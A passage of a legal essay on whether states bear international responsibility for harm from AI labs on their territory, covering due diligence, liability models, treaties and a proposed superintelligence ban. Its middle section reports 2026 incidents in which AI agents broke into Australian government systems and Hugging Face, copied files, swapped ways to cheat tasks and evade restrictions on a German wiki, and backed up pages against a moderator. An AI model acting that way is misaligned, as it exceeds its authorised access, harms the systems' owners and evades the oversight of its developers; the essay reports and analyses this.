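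The United States is less sceptical of this duty in practice than in its legal doctrine. In May 2021 a criminal group, DarkSide, attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was responsible, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the group appeared to be based there. Russia could make much the same argument to the United States about an American AI lab. The United States also accepts, as a matter of policy, that a state which is notified of harmful activity from its territory must take reasonable steps to address it. The gap between the two camps is therefore fairly small once another government has complained, but wider before then, when prevention would do the most good. Their disagreement also affects what the victim may lawfully do if the notified state does not act.

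Whether the duty covers non-physical harm is also disputed. The Tallinn experts did not require physical damage, but they disagreed about how serious the consequences had to be. Walton, in *Duties Owed* (2017), would extend the duty behind the Trail Smelter case to state-sponsored cyber attacks and count some intangible economic damage. Walton's main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers and exposed thousands of confidential documents. It would be odd to count the computers but not the documents, which may have been worth more. But few governments have adopted this argument. Of the states that called cyber due diligence binding, only Costa Rica and Norway relied on the principle of transboundary harm. An AI agent that secretly copied a foreign company's files would be a difficult case under Walton's approach and would fall outside the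 Prevention Articles.

### Paying without fault

Under a due diligence standard, a government that took proper care is not responsible for the harm, however severe, so some victims get nothing. Strict liability avoids this by requiring payment without proof of fault. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, for example, a state that launches an object into space is liable for any damage the object does on the ground. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

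The main nuclear liability treaties instead make the operator of the plant pay, whoever was at fault. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims don't have to work out whether the builder, a supplier or the operator caused the accident. The treaties usually limit how much the operator must pay and require it to have insurance. But they protect only people in countries that have joined. The Soviet Union had not joined when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to the other countries that the fallout reached.

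Applied to AI, the space model would make the US government pay for any harm an American lab's system caused abroad, which the government would almost certainly reject. Under the nuclear model, the lab and its insurers would pay. Governments would accept this much more readily, but only because it mostly keeps them out of the dispute, so it would do little for a country that wants to hold another government responsible.

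Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, draws on nuclear power, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage to outline how the world might compensate victims of cross-border AI harm. The outline combines strict liability, channelling of liability, shared compensation funds and pooled risk. Tran does not design an institution because Tran thinks an AI arms race makes agreement on binding rules unlikely.

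The approach looks most promising for ordinary losses. In one of Tran's examples, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American model, and the chatbot gives patients false advice. A patient could sue the local company, but it is unclear what the American developer would owe. A fund could pay the patient before that question is settled. Insurers already offer cover for some losses from chatbot errors, because they can identify the victims and estimate the cost. They cannot do that for a rare catastrophe, so governments would probably have to back the fund. Tran asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly produce a public good.

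The Commission preferred prevention to compensation because money often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a country that fears losing its independence to a rival's superintelligence, because no fund could make up for that loss and the rival would have little reason to pay.

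## Whether building a frontier AI system could itself be a breach

No treaty in force forbids a state from developing a powerful general-purpose AI model or requires it to stop a company from doing so. A country that wants to call a foreign training run unlawful therefore has to rely on a more general obligation and show that the other government has already broken it, even though no harm has occurred yet.

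A state can breach some obligations before any harm occurs, so timing is a smaller obstacle to holding it responsible than finding an obligation that covers AI at all. Where an obligation requires a government to take particular steps, as in the Pulp Mills case, the government is in breach as soon as it fails to take them. If governments owed each other a duty to license frontier labs, a home state could be in breach on the day a lab began an unlicensed training run. Other obligations depend on an outcome. In the Bosnian case of 2007, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, however careless the state was beforehand.

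### The right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the most developed argument that such an obligation already exists. It starts from the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration words to mean that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle comes from environmental law, but the three law professors point out that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety use it too, and conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. On this view, the scientific dispute over whether AI could wipe out humanity is the kind of uncertainty the principle was meant to address.

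The paper also argues that precaution requires governments to act, rather than merely excusing them if they do. It cites a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, in which an international tribunal held that states sponsoring private contractors must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks".

They also draw on human rights law, partly because its courts and committees can hear complaints. Companies have no direct obligations under it, but governments must protect people's lives from companies. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to address "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and considers that a state can be in breach even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. If frontier AI is a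 dangerous activity, a state with no such rules for its labs is already in breach.

Each step has some authority behind it, but the first is shaky. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars confine precaution to the environment, and that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. They want developers to have to prove that their models are safe, but concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse it in the Pulp Mills case. The mining example also has a gap, because the sponsoring states already had a duty under the law of the sea to supervise their contractors, and precaution made that duty stricter rather than creating it.

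The uncertain probability of an AI catastrophe also makes a breach harder to establish. In a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. It also rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that they were in specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive and prefer the court's cases on dangerous activities. But most of those cases reached the court after an accident, such as a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people.

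They also cite a complaint against Australia by people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The islanders won on other grounds but lost on the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government could defend its AI policy in the same way, but the defence would be weaker if its own labs were predicting superintelligence within three years.

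The biggest difficulty for a foreign country is that the UN treaty obliges a state to respect the rights of people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, under which a state can be responsible to people abroad for harm that originates on its territory. The European court ruled differently in April 2024, when six young Portuguese people sued Portugal and 32 other countries over climate change. It held that the other 32 had no jurisdiction over them. The United States has long denied that the UN treaty applies abroad, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues can answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds all states. But customary law has no court of its own, and access to a court was one of the main reasons for turning to human rights.

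The argument would work much better for someone suing their own government. On the same day in 2024, the European court held that Switzerland had violated the rights of a group of older Swiss women because its climate legislation had serious gaps. A British resident could bring a similar case about Google DeepMind, after first trying the British courts. But the Swiss judgment, like the climate opinion, relied on a scientific consensus, and there is no such consensus about AI.

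Even a successful claim might not achieve much. Governments have some freedom to choose how they protect life, and the article leaves open what the rules for AI should contain. Critics of AI regulation, such as the law professor John McGinnis, argue that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a good argument for having rules, but a court could not use it to decide whether rules like California's are strict enough.

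### Threats of force

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten force as well as to use it. The International Court of Justice has given little support to the argument, which a rival might make, that a government threatens everyone else by letting its labs build a potentially decisive weapon. In the Nicaragua case, the court found no rule limiting how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from limits the state has accepted. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it did not treat possessing them as an unlawful threat in itself. If possessing a nuclear arsenal is not automatically a threat, building a model that customers mostly use to write software is very unlikely to be one.

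A verbal threat can be a breach. In 2000 the Surinamese navy approached an oil rig that a Canadian company was using in disputed waters under a licence from Guyana, and gave it twelve hours to leave or face the consequences. An arbitral tribunal later held that this was an unlawful threat of force. A government that told a rival to surrender before the government's superintelligence was ready would be in a similar position, but the breach would be the ultimatum, not building the model. The rule is more awkward for a state that practises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because that regime works only if the state threatens its rivals.

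### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, and by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it.

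The Council of Europe's AI convention would not forbid frontier AI. Governments must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, as the European Commission (2025) explains, a government can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the rules, the EU will use its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures but not specified them. The convention also excludes national security and most research on systems not yet available for use. A model that a lab keeps for its own researchers would therefore usually fall outside the convention, unless the lab tested it in a way that could interfere with people's rights.

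### The weapons conventions

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons are examples of real prohibitions. Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development of such weapons on its territory. This covers private development, so a government cannot excuse itself by saying that a company did the work. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to pass criminal laws against private violations and to extend those laws to their citizens abroad. Under the same treaty, international inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants.

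Both conventions already apply to AI in a limited way. If a lab trained a model specifically to design a biological weapon, its government would have to stop it. A general-purpose model is different because the biological convention's ban depends on purpose. It covers agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and a general-purpose model has many peaceful uses. An intermediate case is a general-purpose model that would give a terrorist real help with a pathogen. The convention requires states to prevent biological weapons but not the spread of knowledge about how to make them. Even so, a government that knew about such a model and did nothing would have a weak defence if someone used it to make a weapon.

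The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies. Frontier labs would surely make the same objection.

### Resolution 1540

Treaties bind only the states that join them, but the UN Security Council can bind every member state by acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It did this for weapons of mass destruction in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had just confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

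The resolution places three main requirements on states. They must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using them. They must also control the related materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports. A state with no such laws is in breach even if no terrorist has ever entered the country. A committee of the Council reviews states' reports but cannot punish states that fail to comply.

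A similar resolution on AI could use much of this, with states counting and guarding advanced chips instead of uranium. But Resolution 1540 could rely on decades of weapons treaties to establish what it covered, whereas governments have not agreed on which AI systems are too dangerous to build. A new resolution would have to define them, perhaps by the amount of computing power used in training.

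An AI version of Resolution 1540 would also need a different definition of a non-state actor. The 2004 resolution's definition covers only those "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A lab with a government licence could claim to have that authority, so copying the definition might exempt every frontier lab. The resolution also placed no limits on the nuclear powers' own arsenals. If an AI version similarly exempted government projects, the United States could comply by nationalising its labs and continuing their work.

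Finally, it would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026 suggests that this is a long way off. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the French foreign minister came closest to supporting the idea, urging states to make common rules through the UN and strengthen safeguards. Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and companies were transparent. China's ambassador called for cooperation, and for equal weight on development and security. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, roughly the opposite of the approach in Resolution 1540. In Xinhua's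 summary, none of the five suggested that building a frontier model was already unlawful.

The invited experts went further than most of the diplomats. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That ban is probably the most realistic subject for a resolution, because it would extend a prohibition states have already accepted, but it would do little for a country worried about superintelligence.

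### How a new treaty would create the obligation

People who want to ban superintelligence generally accept that no ban exists yet. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The fullest text so far is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

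Article I forbids a state to develop superintelligence and requires it to prevent anyone else within its jurisdiction from doing so. Article IV bars states from permitting any entity to train a model with more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The state must report any training run above 10^22 calculations in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to monitored facilities within 120 days.

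These limits deal with the uncertainty that weakens the human rights argument, because a complaining state would have to prove only that a lab had exceeded the limit, not that a particular model was dangerous. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption is harsh on companies with narrower aims, such as improving a translation program, though an international technical body could grant exceptions. The ban would also cover work the labs now do routinely. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the main threshold in mid-2025.

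The companies would not be parties, so each government would have to bind them through its own law. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes a domestic agency that would enforce the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1998 American law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms, and the changes to the Clean Air Act after the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. They add that the US government could take over private chips if it paid for them.

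The draft is less clear about a government that does its best and fails. The Biological Weapons Convention requires states to take "necessary measures" to prevent violations, whereas MIRI's Article I simply requires them to prevent development. On a literal reading, a state would be in breach even if a lab hid a training run from a competent and honest regulator. Article IV suggests a more lenient reading, because it requires a government that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it, which would be odd if the discovery already proved the government's guilt. The drafters should settle which reading applies. A strict rule would give governments more reason to look hard for hidden projects, but also a reason to keep quiet about what they found.

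MIRI suggests that the United States and China might begin by tracking chips at home and then notify each other of major training runs. If they made notification binding, a government that stayed silent about a large run would be in breach as soon as the run began. Binding notification would be a much smaller concession than a ban, and a rival could prove a breach fairly easily.

### Who could complain, and what they could demand

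Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, an injured state can complain of a breach, and so can other states if the obligation protects a common interest. In 2012 the International Court of Justice allowed Belgium to sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, because every party to the convention against torture has an interest in seeing the others comply. Any party to an AI treaty could probably complain on the same basis. Without a treaty, a state would have to rely on the duty to prevent transboundary harm. In its climate opinion, the court held that states owe this duty to all other states where the climate is concerned, but no court has extended that to AI.

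Finding a place to bring a complaint would be harder, since neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states can take complaints to the Security Council, but either country could use its veto there. In 2022, Russia used this procedure to demand an investigation into laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council refused.

If a state did win, it could first demand cessation, meaning that the wrongdoing state must end a continuing breach. If that breach is a failure to regulate labs, the government must regulate them, but the training run can continue under the new rules. The winning state could have the run stopped only if the other state had an obligation not to permit it.

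The winning state could also ask for guarantees that the breach will not happen again. Germany asked for such a guarantee after the United States executed two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, without telling them of their right to consular help. The court was satisfied with an American programme to inform officials of their duties. An AI equivalent might be a new licensing authority or regular inspections.

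Reparation is hard to apply when the system has caused no harm, because there is no damage to pay for. A court might simply declare that the state broke the law. If a treaty banned the training run, however, another party could ask for restitution, meaning a return to the situation before the breach. The obvious way to do this would be to delete the model, though it would be hard to prove that no copies remained.

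In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, before anyone had proved that the tests caused serious harm. The International Court of Justice ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while the case continued, but France kept testing. The following year France's president and ministers announced that the tests would end, and the court held that these statements were legally binding, so it had nothing left to decide. An American president could similarly create a legal obligation without a treaty by publicly promising that no lab in the country would train a model above a certain size, if the president meant the promise to be binding.

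## The 2026 break-ins by American AI agents in Germany and Australia

Most arguments about state responsibility for AI concern harm that has not happened yet, but some fairly small incidents occurred in 2026. They involved AI agents, which are models that browse websites, write files and take other actions on a computer without a person approving each step. OpenAI's agents took over a website in Germany and entered government systems in Australia. There is no sign that anyone at the company wanted them to.

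### Germany, Australia and Hugging Face

The German incident began in May. CP24's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters report, describes more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a community-edited German-language site for programmers. The agents used the site to swap ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions. When its moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered the activity in late August and published their findings on 4 September. By then OpenAI had known about it for weeks, according to people familiar with the matter. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that the company later admitted its incident reporting needed to improve. It is not clear when, or whether,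 OpenAI told the German government.

The Australian breach took place on 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra). *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal test model how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it could not find the figure, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, copied internal files and left some of its own files there. *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (ABC News, 2026) describes the breach as probably the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

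OpenAI's models had also gone to three other Australian agencies in June. The company told the four of them on different dates, as Stanciuc reports:

| Agency | What the models obtained | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | Internal files and statistics | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Survey totals | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | System settings and logs | 18 September |
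| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Files that appear to have been public | 24 September |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay in warning Australia from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and it used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The email came 84 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. Services Australia staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal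 in June* (2026), relaying reporting by the Guardian, says that according to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody noticed for more than a week. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its role five days after Hugging Face made the breach public. Because both companies are American, the case raises few questions between states. But it was the first of the three cases to become public, and it prompted OpenAI to search its old training and evaluation runs, where it found the Australian breaches.

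### Attribution to the United States

OpenAI's conduct was almost certainly not attributable to the United States. No published account suggests that an American official asked for the research, let alone the intrusion. OpenAI was testing its own product, not exercising any public power. The American government has not adopted the intrusion as its own, the way Iran adopted the seizure of the American embassy. Federal contracts with OpenAI would not change this unless the government had used one to order this particular work.

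The answer would be different if the American health department had used the same agent to compare drug prices abroad. The department is an organ of the state, so the United States could hardly avoid responsibility by saying that the software had exceeded its instructions. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state which deploys an AI system is responsible for its reasonably foreseeable consequences. That argument does not cover AI systems that private companies deploy.

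### What Washington knew

That leaves due diligence, which depends largely on what the American government knew or should have known. The case against the government is weak for the period before July, because there was no public report of an AI agent from a frontier lab breaking into anyone's systems, and OpenAI itself did not identify the Medicare breach until August. A complaining state could argue that the general danger was obvious, since the labs advertised their models' skill at finding security flaws, and that Washington had the means to act, as it had shown with its order to Anthropic six days before the Medicare breach. But the government could have known that a model was able to hack without knowing that a lab was running one on the internet without safeguards.

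After the Hugging Face breach, the United States could no longer plausibly claim to have no reason to look. That same month Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, and in September it reported a fourth incident. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also tried and failed that summer to get into the website of the US Department of Education. If the department's staff noticed, the government had direct evidence of its own.

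A careful government would probably have asked every frontier lab in July to check its records and warn any foreign victims. It's unclear whether the US government did. If it didn't, that might explain part of Australia's wait for a warning, but not the breach, which was already over. The law did little to help the government learn of the breach. California's SB 53 requires labs to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably didn't qualify. A report to California would have mattered under international law, which treats a California agency as an organ of the United States, just like a federal one.

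The *Tallinn Manual* takes a narrower view of due diligence, which does not require prevention. On that view, the United States has an easy defence over Medicare, because there was nothing left to stop by the time anyone knew. Its defence is weaker in the German case, because the agents were active on the wiki for weeks. If the US government had learned of this in June, it could have told OpenAI to pull them out.

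It is also difficult to establish where the agents were running. CP24 reports that the researchers who studied the wiki traced much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which has data centres in many countries. The United States is OpenAI's home state wherever the agents ran, but another country may have been the host state.

### How much harm the agents did

Australia's own government has made it hard to argue that the harm was significant. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Marles, then acting prime minister, as calling the impact "relatively minor". He said that the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and that the system "has not been in any way compromised". It was reasonable to tell worried patients this, but American lawyers would rely on it in answering any Australian claim.

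Stanciuc reports that the model took login credentials, but OpenAI said in an email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence of this. Smalley and Greig call the information in the portal private and consider the breach significant because most Australians deal with Medicare. But Medicare enrolment does not measure the damage done by copying statistics about the programme. Stolen credentials would be a better reason to consider the breach significant, since Australia might have had to replace them and check everything they gave access to.

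Even so, the International Law Commission's articles on prevention would not cover the Medicare breach, because they apply only to harm from physical consequences. The breach probably also fell short of the "serious adverse consequences" that the *Tallinn Manual* requires. The harm in Germany was smaller still and was mostly the moderator's lost time.

The incidents are more useful to a complaining state as evidence of risk. A model that breaks into a health agency to answer a question about skin medicines might well break into a hospital, a risk that a government could call speculative before 2026.

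### Sovereignty without intent

Australia or Germany might argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty, regardless of how much damage it caused. Strictly speaking, only a state can violate another state's sovereignty, so OpenAI's agents did not. But the argument still matters for due diligence, because lawyers generally ask whether the private conduct would have been unlawful if the state had done it itself.

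The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, writing for the blog EJIL: Talk! in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), warns that incidents like those in Germany and Australia, which have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, might soon involve two states. For example, a model that a state uses to defend itself might carry out an operation against another country without its operators' knowledge. The example raises the question of whether the first state would have violated the other's sovereignty if nobody intended the operation.

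Van Benthem takes two grounds for a violation of sovereignty from the *Tallinn Manual*: infringement of a state's territorial integrity, and interference with or usurpation of inherently governmental functions. She assumes for her analysis that respect for sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right, which Britain, for one, has disputed.

States disagree about how much an intruder must do to infringe territorial integrity. Some think unauthorised access to a network is enough, while others require damage or some loss of function. Lawfare explains the disagreement partly by self-interest, since a strict rule protects a state's own networks but also restricts its operations in foreign ones. Australia would win under the strict rule, because the agent entered a government server and wrote files to it, but would probably lose if damage or loss of function were required. Germany is badly placed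 to complain about the wiki, because its government said in 2021 that negligible effects below a certain threshold do not violate sovereignty by themselves.

The second ground does not help much either. Running a national health insurance system is arguably a governmental function, but Medicare went on paying claims while the agent copied its statistics. Running a wiki for programmers is not a governmental function.

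Lack of intent would probably not have excused the United States if the agent had been its own. The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility do not generally require intent; whether it is needed depends on the particular obligation. Marques argues that the law increasingly judges cyber operations by their effects, what caused them and what the state could reasonably have foreseen, and that AI strengthens this trend because a model's behaviour often can't be traced to anyone's intention. This seems right for sovereignty, which protects the victim state whatever the intruder intended. Otherwise a government could run a badly supervised agent against its rivals' networks and escape responsibility by truthfully saying that it had not intended any particular break-in.

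### Whom the injured governments addressed

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to the company about the breach, which he disclosed in New York on 23 September while attending the UN General Assembly. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he said he had spoken to Altman that day to express "Australia's extreme concern" and his disappointment at the delay. He announced a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee and promised advice on whether to involve the federal police. The inquiry would also consider whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

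Australia is not known to have made any public demand of the US government. The European Commission has reportedly put its own questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is less clear whether the Commission or the German government also raised the matter with the US government.

OpenAI gave Australia much of what a state would owe after a wrongful act. It published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again on 6 October at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches, said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and supported mandatory reporting. OpenAI also offered Australian governments and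 businesses credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund. In the law of state responsibility, these steps would roughly correspond to satisfaction, assurances against repetition and perhaps some compensation.

Albanese understandably went to OpenAI, which had the facts and could change its testing within days. A complaint to Washington would have needed a contested legal theory and might have annoyed an ally. Australia also wants American AI firms to invest there. In *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz as saying that the two sides should be able to work it out for that reason. Rajesh Veeraraghavan, another academic in the article, thinks responsibility should rest solely with the AI companies. Many governments may agree with him as long as the companies apologise and the damage is small.

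### What would change the answer

A second break-in of the same kind would put the United States in a much weaker position, because it could no longer say that it had not known and would have to show what it had done since the first. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and that the company says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff. If one lab can take these measures within a few months, a government that doesn't require them of other labs is neglecting an available precaution. But if the United States had made such measures compulsory and a lab had secretly evaded them, it might still have met its duty.

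Greater damage would settle whether the harm was significant, but it would not make OpenAI's conduct attributable to the United States. Suppose an agent had stopped Medicare from paying claims for a week and some patients had gone without treatment. That would be serious harm and an interference with a governmental function, but Australia would still have to show that the United States had failed to take reasonable care. However, the standard of care rises with the danger, and after 2026 the danger is fairly easy to foresee.

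The clearest breach would be to ignore a warning. If Australia told the State Department that an American lab's agent was inside its systems, and Washington did nothing, the United States would fall short even of its own policy on such warnings, and of what it asked of Russia after the Colonial Pipeline attack. American officials can hardly claim to have missed Albanese's press conference, but he named OpenAI there and asked nothing of the US government. A short diplomatic note, sent alongside the call to Altman, would have taken Australia very little effort and made the next complaint much stronger.

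## The harboring doctrine and the unwilling or unable test

Governments have argued for nearly two centuries about what a state may do when private fighters attack it from a neighbour's territory. In 1837 American sympathisers were using a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. British forces crossed into New York, set fire to the boat and killed two Americans. In later letters, Britain complained that its protests had achieved nothing and that an American militia regiment had looked on while rebels fired from American soil. The United States replied that the border was too long for either country to guard every mile. Its secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence so urgent that it left "no moment for deliberation". *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks 2012) draws on these letters because the two governments were already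 arguing about whether the host state could have stopped the attackers and how hard it had tried.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice considered an American claim that Nicaragua had attacked El Salvador by arming rebels there. The court held that supplying a group with weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, so the victim may not use force in self-defence against the supplier. Judge Jennings objected in his dissent that this let a state do almost anything short of sending its own army. Tsagourias (2025) largely agrees in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*. The UN's 1974 definition of aggression covers a state's "substantial involvement" in a group's attack, and Tsagourias thinks the court left those words with almost no meaning. In the court's view, giving a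 group somewhere to live and train fell well short of an armed attack.

### The demands on the Taliban

In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The United States fired missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan, and President Clinton said that countries which persistently host terrorists "have no right to be safe havens". The UN Security Council condemned the bombings but did not recognise a right of self-defence against them.

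The Security Council reacted differently to the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Bush said that evening that the United States would make no distinction between the terrorists and those who harbored them. The next day the Council adopted Resolution 1368, which recognized the right of self-defense and warned that those "aiding, supporting or harbouring" the perpetrators would be held accountable. Later that month Bush demanded that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and close its training camps, or share the terrorists' fate. On 28 September the Council adopted the binding Resolution 1373, which requires every state to deny safe haven to terrorists, cut off their money and stop them from using its territory against other countries.

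The Taliban did not comply, and on 7 October the United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan. In a letter to the Council that day, the United States said the Taliban had made the September attacks possible by letting al-Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base. *State Responsibility for the Acts of Private Armed Groups* (Jinks, 2003) points out that the United States did not try to show that al-Qaeda had acted on the Taliban's behalf or that the Taliban had known about the plot.

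Neither resolution authorised the war or attributed the attacks to Afghanistan. The Council also referred to "terrorist attacks" rather than the "armed attack" that Article 51 requires, and Jinks suspects that its members were unsure how to classify what had happened. Still, he thinks the Council endorsed the American position in substance. NATO and the Organization of American States both invoked their mutual defence clauses, and in November the Council condemned the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaeda. The United States had broad support, but it is much less clear which legal rule its supporters had accepted.

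### What harboring could mean in law

Under the strongest version of the harboring doctrine, a group's attack counts as the act of the state that shelters it. Jinks thought that the response to the September 11 attacks might have lowered the threshold for attribution this far, so that a victim would no longer have to show that the host controlled the group. He considered this a mistake. Under such a rule, the United States would have had to answer for war crimes committed by the contras and by the Afghan militias it supported against the Taliban. Al-Qaeda's attacks might have been attributed to Yemen, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Sudan and the Philippines, some of which the United States needed as partners. Captured terrorists could also have argued that they were a state's soldiers and so entitled to prisoner-of-war privileges.

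Jinks's warnings were reasonable, but the International Court of Justice has not adopted the lower threshold, and it still required effective control in the Bosnian genocide case in 2007. Tsagourias adds that states using force against armed groups since 2001 have mostly said they were attacking the group and not the host state, which suggests they did not think the host had committed the group's attack.

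A more modest claim is that harboring is itself a wrong, and that the host is responsible for it but not for the attack. Jinks preferred this approach, which has much better support, including the Corfu Channel judgment and a 1970 UN declaration that forbids states to acquiesce in organised activities on their territory aimed at terrorism elsewhere. Resolution 1373 made the duty more specific. A breach does not by itself entitle anyone to bomb the host, and a host is in breach only if it has really failed to act against the group. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's complaint that Zaire had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels, because the rebels were in remote, difficult terrain where neither government could have stopped them.

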